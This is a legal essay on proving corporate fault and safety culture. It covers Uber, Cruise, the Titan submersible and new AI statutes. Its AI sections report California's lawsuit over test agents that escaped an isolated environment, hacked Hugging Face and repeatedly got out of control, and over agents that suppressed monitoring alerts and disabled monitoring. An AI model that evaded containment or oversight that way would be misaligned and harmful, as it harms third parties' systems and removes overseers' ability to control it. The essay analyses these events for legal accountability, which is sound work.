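In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as WAMC (2019) reported. The NTSB did not adopt its report until more than eight months later. Local prosecutors had passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because they had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019).

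Polk returned the case so that the local prosecutors could consider charging the operator, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). They charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the dead woman's family within days of the crash.

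The NTSB's finding might not have changed Polk's mind. Under Arizona's criminal code, a company is generally guilty of a felony only if its directors or a senior manager took part in the criminal conduct, authorised it or "recklessly tolerated" it. Prosecutors could have argued that Uber's managers tolerated phone use by checking so rarely. Uber would have answered that it banned phones, trained its operators and dismissed nine people for breaking the rule. Senior managers chose to use one operator per car, but that was a poor judgement about risk rather than a crime in itself.

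The case against Uber would have looked much stronger under Britain's corporate manslaughter statute. A jury there could have treated the reduced crew, the unwatched footage and the lack of a safety manager as evidence of how senior managers organised the testing. Uber might still have escaped conviction, because the breach would have had to be gross and the operator's own conduct was very bad. Arizona's law, not weak evidence, was therefore part of the reason the NTSB's finding had no criminal equivalent.

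### What a jury may hear from investigators

If the family had sued Uber, their lawyers could not have shown the jury the NTSB's finding. The U.S. Code bars both sides in a damages suit from using any part of the NTSB's report on the accident. Official reports are otherwise often admissible in civil cases, under the hearsay exception for public investigations.

Some courts have read the ban narrowly. A federal court in Colorado held in 1989 that it covered only the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause, so jurors could see the rest of a report. Judge Conlon (1991) rejected that reading in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, a case about a United Airlines crash that killed 112 people. The claimants wanted to use the report partly to support punitive damages. Conlon noted that the probable cause finding took up one paragraph of a 123-page report, and reasoned that admitting the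 rest would put the investigators' opinions at the centre of the trial, when Congress had wanted to keep the NTSB out of such lawsuits and let the jury reach its own view.

The statute does not bar the factual reports that individual investigators write, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* separates from the Board's own report. Investigators may also testify about what they observed, normally in a deposition (sworn questioning before the trial). A claimant could therefore have used a factual report to prove that Uber had no safety manager and that supervisors seldom checked the cameras. Jurors would have had to decide for themselves whether that amounted to a poor safety culture.

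A party can't avoid the ban by hiring an expert to repeat the report's conclusion. In a helicopter case, a federal court in Washington state struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. An expert on safety culture would have to base an opinion on the underlying evidence.

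Other investigators work under similar rules. The Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority* reproduces a ban on using the board's conclusions, findings or recommendations in damages suits. The Coast Guard's rule is stricter. Under the U.S. Code's *Information barred in legal proceedings*, even the Coast Guard's findings of fact are inadmissible in civil cases, and claimants can't demand the report in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

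These bans do not apply to criminal trials, but the hearsay rule still stops prosecutors from using such a report against a defendant. They can, however, read it and call the same witnesses. The bans also don't cover an inquiry that a company commissions itself, like the Baker Panel, so the ordinary rules of evidence apply to its report.

### Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis, commissioned an inquiry into a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver had knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Fortune (2024), the car's software wrongly classed the event as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

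Cruise staff briefed regulators the next day. They tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but a poor internet connection kept freezing it. Nobody from Cruise then told the regulators what they had missed, although some employees knew. Later that month California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits to run cars without drivers.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to Rogerson's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (2024). They found no deliberate attempt to mislead regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) quotes their explanation, which included failed leadership, uncoordinated internal processes and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. The lawyers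 did not think that staying silent about the frozen video quite amounted to concealment, but according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), they thought it revealed a lot about the company's culture.

The inquiry was about candour, so it provides less evidence about how safely Cruise built its cars. The firm was working for Cruise and had far better access than an outsider would have had, but Cruise had an obvious interest in the firm's conclusion that nobody meant to deceive.

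The state regulator that licenses taxi services used the report directly in its case against Cruise over what the company had withheld. Cruise offered to settle in January 2024, and the judge ordered it to attach the report to its request for approval of the settlement (Cruise, 2024). It was approved that June and cost Cruise $112,500. That September, Cruise paid the federal road safety regulator a further $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

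In November 2024 Cruise also admitted, in a deferred prosecution agreement, that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. This is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding that nobody intended to mislead regulators, although much of the firm's account concerned meetings, while the charge concerned a written report. Prosecutors did not have to accept the company's account of its own state of mind. As at Texas City, they charged a specific failure they could prove from a document, and the charge did not depend on the company's attitude to officials.

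### The Titan

The submersible *Titan* imploded on 18 June 2023 while diving to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive of its operator, OceanGate.

A Coast Guard board investigated the implosion of the submersible Titan for two years and held public hearings. Unlike the NTSB, such a board is expected to consider whether misconduct or negligence contributed to an accident and whether there is evidence of a crime. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) lists OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection of the vessel as the primary factors. It lists a "toxic workplace culture" further down, alongside weak regulation and an ineffective whistleblower system. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also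 criticised the company's engineering process.

OceanGate used firings and threats of firing to stop employees and contractors from raising safety concerns, according to Courthouse News. Sensors on the hull had produced worrying data during the 2022 expedition, but the company did not act on it or store the vessel properly over the winter. A record like this would count as toleration of a known risk in almost any jurisdiction.

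The law could have dealt with OceanGate without any theory of organisational fault. According to ABC News' *Titan submersible disaster caused by design flaws, company failures* (2026), the board found that Rush himself had been negligent, and its investigators would have recommended manslaughter charges had he lived. When the chief executive of a small company designs the product and dismisses his critics, the company's culture is largely his own conduct. OceanGate could still legally have been prosecuted after his death, but it stopped operating within weeks, leaving little to punish.

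The family of one passenger, the explorer Paul-Henri Nargeolet, is suing OceanGate for more than $50 million and alleges gross negligence, WKOA reported. The two sides were still arguing over documents in June 2026, according to Law360's *OceanGate Claims Explorer's Estate Withholding Critical Docs*. The family can't put the Coast Guard's report before a jury, so it will have to prove the sensor data and the dismissals with other evidence.

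Canadian investigators reached similar conclusions about the hull in 2026. They also found that several Canadian agencies had each held important information about the *Titan*, and the safety board's chair said that "no one was responsible for connecting the dots". The three engineers at the invented developer also each held important information that no one was responsible for putting together.

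### When a finding had consequences

Findings of poor culture had the most effect where officials could act on a judgement about future risk. Australia's banking regulator did this when it raised the Commonwealth Bank's capital requirement. California did much the same when it suspended Cruise's permits, although no one had yet published a finding about culture. Regulators can lift such measures when the company improves, whereas a conviction is permanent.

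In the criminal cases, prosecutors charged something other than the way the company was run, and addressed that, if at all, in the terms of the deal. Boeing's promise to build an ethical culture is the clearest example, and prosecutors did not base a charge on the later expert review of its safety culture. This approach is sensible because a missing procedure or a false report is much easier to prove than an attitude, but the penalty then reflects the smaller wrong. A jury that heard only about BP's paperwork would not decide whether BP was to blame for running the refinery as it did.

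If an independent board investigated the invented AI developer, it could fairly conclude within a few months that the safety culture was poor, citing the launch bonuses, the closed warnings and the engineers' lack of any way to pool what they knew. It would not need to decide whether anyone was reckless, or whether that culture or a simple oversight had left the internet connection open. A regulator with power over testing could then stop the tests until the developer had fixed the problem.

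The outside firm would gain more from the investigation than from its conclusion. If the board operated under the NTSB's rules, the firm could use the investigators' factual reports to establish when the monitors went off, who had closed the warnings and how often other teams had done the same. The firm would still have to persuade a jury that these facts amounted to fault.

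## Duties on AI developers and the cases now brought

AI developers generally need no permit to test a model, so an official who thinks a developer's safety culture is poor cannot suspend its tests the way California suspended Cruise's driverless cars. But since 2025 the European Union, California and New York have given the developers of the most capable models duties that affect how they run themselves. California has also sued OpenAI under older, more general laws over an attack that the state's Attorney General blames on the company's culture.

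### Europe's measure on risk culture

Of the three, only the European Union mentions culture. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone to build a chemical weapon or escaping human control. Most of the detail on how to do this is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it some other way.

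Under Measure 8.3 of the safety chapter, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The measure gives seven examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about serious risks.
- The people who assess risks have enough independence, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
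- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against current or former staff who tell the authorities about serious risks, if they have good grounds to believe what they say.

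The invented developer would do badly on the fifth indicator, because its managers closed two warnings without acting on them, and probably on the third, because of the launch bonuses. But the indicators are only examples, and the Code does not require a company to meet a set number of them. Falling short on one would not by itself break the law. The Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its wider duty to assess and reduce risk, and the closed warnings would be part of the evidence.

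Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they have broken the rules "intentionally or negligently". A European fine therefore requires fault, which raises the usual question of whose fault it has to be.

German law allowed a data protection fine against a company only if the authorities could attribute the breach to an identified person. In 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the EU's Court of Justice held that this was incompatible with EU law. A regulator must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but need not name the individual or show that management knew. It is enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful.

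If the court reads the AI Act in the same way, the Commission could fine a developer even though engineers A, B and C each had a decent excuse. That would be organisational fault in substance, though based on negligence rather than culture. It is less clear how far the Act covers the test of a model the developer has not yet released in Europe.

### Safety frameworks in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which must explain, among other things, how the company judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around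 human oversight. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

The statute does not mention culture. Its closest provision requires a company to describe the internal governance it uses to make sure it follows its framework.

A developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its seriousness. The statute requires no particular state of mind. If the invented developer's framework promised round-the-clock monitoring, the developer broke the law when C's team switched the monitors off, whether or not any agents got out. In an ordinary negligence case, the same broken promise would be only some evidence of carelessness.

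A breach of the framework is much easier to prove than a bad culture, but it shows less about the company, because even a conscientious developer would be in breach after one lapse. The developer also writes the framework itself, and vague commitments are hard to breach.

SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or give warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.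 A model's escape might not qualify if it only damages another firm's computers.

The whistleblower provisions may be the most useful part of the Act for proving organisational fault. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers, update them monthly, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Many of the cases against companies failed because nobody senior knew of the problem. A warning sent through this channel should reach people whose knowledge counts as the company's, even under California's strict rule on punitive damages. But the channel covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act, and Engineer B might not have thought that one odd escape attempt was either.

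New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
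| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General |
| Mentions culture | Yes | No | No |
| Is breaking one's own framework a wrong? | Not by itself, but it is evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

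None of this gives the outside firm a claim. Neither state law lets injured third parties sue, although employees can sue over retaliation under SB 53. California courts presume negligence when a defendant violates a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed, but the developer would argue that SB 53 is about catastrophes and that damage to a few servers is not a catastrophe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

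In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model could hack, in what it believed was an isolated environment (City & State PA, 2026). The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone's (2026) Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

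Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets but no other models, datasets or applications that customers use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August.

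OpenAI acknowledged in its own report of 26 August that the models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised parts of its research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring.

These events are much like the invented case, but the public record doesn't yet show whether knowledge was split among several OpenAI employees, as it was among A, B and C, or whether one manager knew everything.

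### California's lawsuit

State officials reacted quickly. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and told the company to keep all its records of the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served one at the end of September.

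Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and leaves room to add others. It names no individual. Bonta alleges that the attack was "the predictable result of an internal culture" in which growth and fast development came before safety and accountability. His more specific allegations are that OpenAI:

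- removed safeguards from its models during testing, although it knew that they could behave deceptively and destructively;
- told the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight;
- "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already got out and were misusing other people's systems;
- broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

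Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The incidents include attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government health databases, and one on OpenAI's own systems.

These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI is least likely to dispute its own admissions. But the number of incidents alone doesn't show how serious they were, because "lost control" may cover anything from the Hugging Face attack to an agent that briefly reached a website it should not have. OpenAI also had no general duty to publish each incident.

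The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two kinds of organisational fault, and Bonta does not yet have to choose between them. A company that ignored the signs knew of the danger and accepted it, whereas a company that missed them was careless about looking.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. California gives defendants 30 days after service to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer was probably not due before mid-December.

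### Whether either claim requires fault

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Supreme Court has described liability under this law as strict, so Bonta does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI was careless or intended to mislead. A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed its own statements. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law, so the state could try to base this claim on a breach of SB 53, although SB 53 is not among the statutes on the complaint's title page.

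The second claim is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights a community shares. California courts usually require fault, meaning intentional, reckless or negligent conduct, unless the activity was abnormally dangerous. In a 2017 decision about lead paint, a California appeal court went further and based liability on the makers' knowledge of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use inside homes. If the judge requires knowledge here, Bonta can easily show that OpenAI knew AI models might carry out cyberattacks, because OpenAI had warned about this for years. It will be harder to show that OpenAI knew its test environment was unsafe.

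OpenAI may also argue that an attack on one company does not interfere with a public right. Bonta answers that the danger extends to anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Judges elsewhere have been wary of expanding public nuisance in this way. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid marketing, ruling that public nuisance did not cover it.

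A California statute in force since January 2026 bars the developer of an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI cannot simply blame the agents. At his press conference, Bonta likewise rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI can still argue that it took reasonable care or that the attack was unforeseeable, at least on the nuisance claim.

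### Why allege a bad culture at all?

Bonta could perhaps win both claims without proving anything about OpenAI's culture. His most important reason for alleging a poor safety culture anyway is to show that similar incidents remain likely. California courts won't order a company to stop doing something that it has already stopped and is unlikely to repeat, and OpenAI says that it has fixed its test environments. If the attack was a single engineering mistake, those repairs may well be enough. But if it resulted from a habit of putting speed first, the next failure will probably come from somewhere else, and better isolation won't prevent it.

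By the same reasoning, a faulty environment calls for a court order about environments, while a faulty culture could justify an order about who approves tests, how warnings are handled and whether there are outside checks. Prosecutors negotiated similar terms with Boeing.

Culture also affects the penalty. Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as well as restitution and the surrender of any profits from the practices. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. But deception cases can involve far more violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. Judges consider how persistent and wilful the misconduct was when setting the amount per violation. Evidence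 that managers knew of earlier escapes and continued would therefore be relevant to the penalty, even though it isn't needed for liability.

Finally, OpenAI's culture may bear directly on whether it misled the public. If the company claimed that safety came first, evidence that it usually put speed first would show that the claim was false. OpenAI would probably reply that such statements are too general to deceive anyone. Bonta would do better to challenge a specific promise, such as constant monitoring, which he can disprove with logs rather than evidence of attitudes.

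A judge will probably decide all this without a jury. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, and judges also decide requests to abate a nuisance. That should reduce the worry that evidence of culture will be prejudicial. The remedies that California lists do not include punitive damages, so the state doesn't need to trace malice to a managing agent under section 3294(b).

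### How good is the public evidence?

OpenAI's disclosures are the best evidence so far. The company cannot object that its official reports are hearsay, even under California's stricter rule, because it authorised them. The disclosures show repeated escapes and weak monitoring, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone tolerated the problem, because of when OpenAI learned about it.

OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This supports an argument that the company lacked knowledge of the attack, but it also suggests that its monitoring was poor. It also matters when OpenAI learned of the earlier signs of escape that Bonta describes. If it knew about them at the time, they are strong evidence that it accepted the risk, which comes close to recklessness. If it found them only when it searched its records afterwards, they are evidence that nobody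 had been looking, which still counts against the company but is further from recklessness.

Later incidents are more relevant to whether the problem will continue. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and Bonta cites this in his complaint. Because this happened just after OpenAI had promised to improve its monitoring, the company will find it harder to persuade a judge that the danger has passed. However, OpenAI found and published these cases itself, as one would hope from a company whose culture was improving.

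METR's investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but it did not cover the managers who decided how to test them. Because METR is a private organisation, its report would not be admissible under the usual hearsay exception for official investigations, and the state would probably need METR's investigators to testify.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and published an essay explaining why. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

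Few people were better placed than Robinson to compare what OpenAI published about safety with what its staff knew. But his essay is hearsay, because he had left the company, and a judge would give little weight to the word "broken" alone. He would be a much more valuable witness if he could describe particular events, such as a request that he soften a finding or a launch that went ahead over an objection. OpenAI's lawyers would cross-examine him on how much he saw of the testing teams, since his job was to write about tests rather than run them.

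Bonta also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress in AI could soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control. The warning is more about the technology than about how OpenAI is managed, since people at a very careful company could sign the same statement.

Sworn evidence from another lawsuit is more reliable but less relevant. In the trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI in the spring of 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his diary to the jury. In 2017, when OpenAI's leaders were considering whether to turn the non-profit into a business, he wrote that "making the money for us sounds great and all". The diary is genuine, dates from the time and was written by a senior leader. But the entry concerns OpenAI's corporate structure nine years before the attack, when the company was a small research laboratory, and it shows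 an interest in money that the leaders of most companies share.

Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He therefore seems to have had little of the most important evidence, the kind of internal messages, pay records and complaint files that made the case against Wells Fargo so strong. He pleads his facts "based on information and belief", a common phrase for facts that a claimant expects to prove later.

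So far, the allegation about culture is largely an inference from results. The inference is that OpenAI must have cared more about speed, because it kept testing while agents kept escaping. Pusateri's reply points to another explanation, that containing these models is hard and every developer struggles with it. That would be a poor defence to negligence, since a whole industry can be careless, but it is a fair objection to blaming one company's culture. If speed was the cause, OpenAI's files should show managers refusing or postponing safeguards that staff had proposed, in order to meet a date. If the state gets the documents it seeks and finds several such decisions, its case will be much stronger than the evidence now in public makes it. If it finds that OpenAI adopted nearly every precaution its staff proposed, the culture allegation will look weak, even though the attack happened.

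### Florida's three approaches

On 1 June 2026, before the attack, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, filed a civil suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted children, and that OpenAI knew it was dangerous. Like California's later case, it includes claims under a consumer protection statute and for public nuisance. According to the ABA Journal, Uthmeier said that the company had put commercial benefits ahead of users' safety and disregarded internal and external warnings.

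Uthmeier has approached organisational fault in the traditional way, by naming a senior person, Altman, as a defendant. He accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct", alleging that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and that he directed, approved and ratified the unlawful behaviour. Lawyers use these terms to make a company answer for its chief executive's state of mind. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports an allegation that OpenAI rushed out its GPT-4o model to beat Google and that Altman overruled safety staff to do it.

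If Florida can prove that, it will have the kind of record that California lacks, in which a named executive rejected a specific warning for a commercial reason. That record would cover one launch, not how OpenAI contained its agents two years later. Some of the complaint's sources are also weak evidence. Its account of Altman's character, for example, relies on a New Yorker article based on interviews with more than a hundred people, and quotes an unnamed board member. Lawyers would have to find such people and persuade them to testify.

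In late September Uthmeier filed a further request in the same case to prevent OpenAI from continuing its development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Florida also has a separate criminal investigation, opened in April.

A criminal case would be much harder, because a person is normally guilty of helping someone else's crime only if they intended to help it happen. OpenAI's staff presumably did not want anybody to be shot, so there may be no guilty employee whose intention the state could attribute to the company. Adding up what employees knew wouldn't help, because the state would need to show a purpose. Uthmeier said in September that he would push for new penalties for chatbot companies that abet crimes (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). Such a law would change little if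 it still required an intention to help. Legislators could instead require only carelessness, or copy Australia and let a jury find the fault in the company's culture.

Other claimants have made similar arguments without waiting for new laws. According to Boone, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users when California filed its case. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development.

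### Delaware's unusual power

Delaware, where both companies that California is suing are incorporated, has its own inquiry into OpenAI. Its Attorney General has a power over the company that most regulators lack, because the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, is a Delaware charity. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware agreed not to object if the company met certain conditions, and California reached similar terms. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee at the Foundation can require the company to hold back a model.

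These conditions come closer to a legal duty to have a good safety culture than anything in SB 53, since they govern how directors weigh safety against profit. To enforce them, Delaware could ask what the directors and the safety committee heard about earlier escapes and what they did next, without having to prove that anybody was reckless or that a poor culture caused the July attack. But the conditions bind only the people at the top. If testing teams made the decisions that mattered and those decisions never reached the board, the directors could have respected every condition, leaving Delaware to ask why nobody told them.

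## Whether safety culture can be measured well enough

In its case about OpenAI's culture, California has so far inferred that culture from what went wrong. Asking employees is a more direct way to learn a company's priorities. Psychologists have done this with safety climate surveys since 1980, mostly in places where workers get hurt, and have learned a fair amount about how far to trust the answers. Nobody seems to have published such a survey from an AI developer.

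### How a survey works

A researcher writes statements such as "My manager would delay a launch to fix a safety problem", and staff rate how strongly they agree with each one, usually from one to five. The statements should be about what the company does, since someone can care about safety and still work for managers who don't. The researcher tries the statements out on a small group, drops the ones that people misread, and averages each person's answers to the rest.

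Safety culture survey scores are useful only if the survey is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what the researcher thinks it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

To test consistency, researchers usually check whether people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. The standard statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form is

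$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of statements and $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between pairs of them. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means two things have no linear relationship. Ten statements with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of about 0.81. Most researchers accept an alpha above 0.7, and climate surveys average about 0.8, so few surveys fail this test. But a researcher can raise alpha by asking nearly the same question several times.

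A climate is something that a group shares, so the researcher must also check that people in the same team give similar answers. A common measure for a single statement is

$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma_E^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the team's answers and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance if everyone answered at random, which is 2 on a five-point scale. Suppose five people in C's team at the invented developer answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The variance is 0.5, so the agreement score is 0.75, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. If they answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the variance is 4 and the score falls below zero. That team has no shared climate, and its average of 3 describes only one person in it.

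A company-wide average can mislead in the same way. If the security staff are content and C's team is not, the average may look acceptable. A prosecutor using Australia's Criminal Code would want the score for C's team, because the Code's test concerns the part of the company where the offence happened.

Validity is harder to establish, partly because researchers don't agree on what belongs in a climate survey. For *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), four specialists examined 29 questionnaires, which contained between 3 and 69 statements. Some asked about things other than climate, such as how dangerous the job is. Firefighting is dangerous even at a well-run station. The same mistake would be easy to make at an AI developer, where many staff worry about the technology itself. Asking them whether their work could cause a catastrophe would partly measure their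 views on AI.

### Climate and injuries

The main test of validity is whether safety climate scores correlate with actual differences in safety. The best-known estimates come from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. One, published in 2009, covered 90 studies of workplace safety. The other, published by Beus and colleagues in 2010, sorted studies by whether the injuries came before or after the survey.

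| What researchers compared | Samples | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One person's view of the climate, and injuries (2009) | 27 | −0.14 |
| A group's shared climate, and injuries (2009) | 13 | −0.39 |
| Earlier injuries, and the group's later climate (2010) | 10 | −0.29 |
| A group's climate, and later injuries (2010) | 11 | −0.24 |

The correlations are negative because a better climate goes with fewer injuries. Group scores correlate much more strongly with injuries than individual ones do, which is a good reason to insist on agreement within teams. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so differences in climate account for about 15 per cent of the variation in injuries between groups at −0.39, and about 6 per cent at −0.24. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) still describes climate as a robust predictor of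 safety outcomes. This is fair for averages over many workplaces, but a lawyer needs to know about one company.

Results also vary widely around the pooled average. Beus and colleagues calculated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries would usually lie between −0.65 and 0.18, so climate may predict injuries quite well in some workplaces and not at all in others. Researchers don't fully know why, but one reason is that the link was weaker when they counted injuries over longer periods. A score from two years before an accident is therefore poor evidence of the climate when the accident happened.

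Injuries also change the climate, because people who see a colleague get hurt tend to think less of their employer's commitment to safety. Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries predict climate (−0.29) better than climate predicts injuries (−0.24), but the difference is small and, with so few samples, could easily be chance. The evidence that each influences the other is firmer. This matters in a lawsuit because if the outside firm's expert surveyed the developer's staff after the agents escaped, the escape itself would probably have lowered the scores. The Baker Panel's survey of BP's refineries had this weakness.

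Injury records are also flawed. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit that suggested workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries, for reasons such as fear of discipline. A company with a bad safety culture can therefore have few recorded injuries, which weakens the measured correlation between culture and injuries. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of building sites in Ethiopia, points out that injured workers may also have left before the researchers arrive.

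The larger difficulty for an AI developer is that these studies are about workplace injuries, which software engineers rarely suffer. The outcomes that matter are a model escaping or the company releasing something dangerous, and a survey that predicts falls from ladders may not predict those. BP had a low injury rate before the Texas City explosion, which shows that a company can prevent everyday injuries and still fail to prevent a disaster.

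### What the nuclear industry does

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because its worst accidents are rare and mostly threaten outsiders. Stephanie Morrow and two colleagues analysed a 2010 safety culture survey of 2,876 workers at 63 American nuclear sites. Sites with better scores did better on some measures of plant performance at the time, but the evidence that the scores predicted later performance was weaker. None of the sites had a serious accident, so the study could not show that culture predicts one. The researchers had to use lesser problems as a substitute, and safety specialists have long disagreed about whether small failures and disasters have the same causes.

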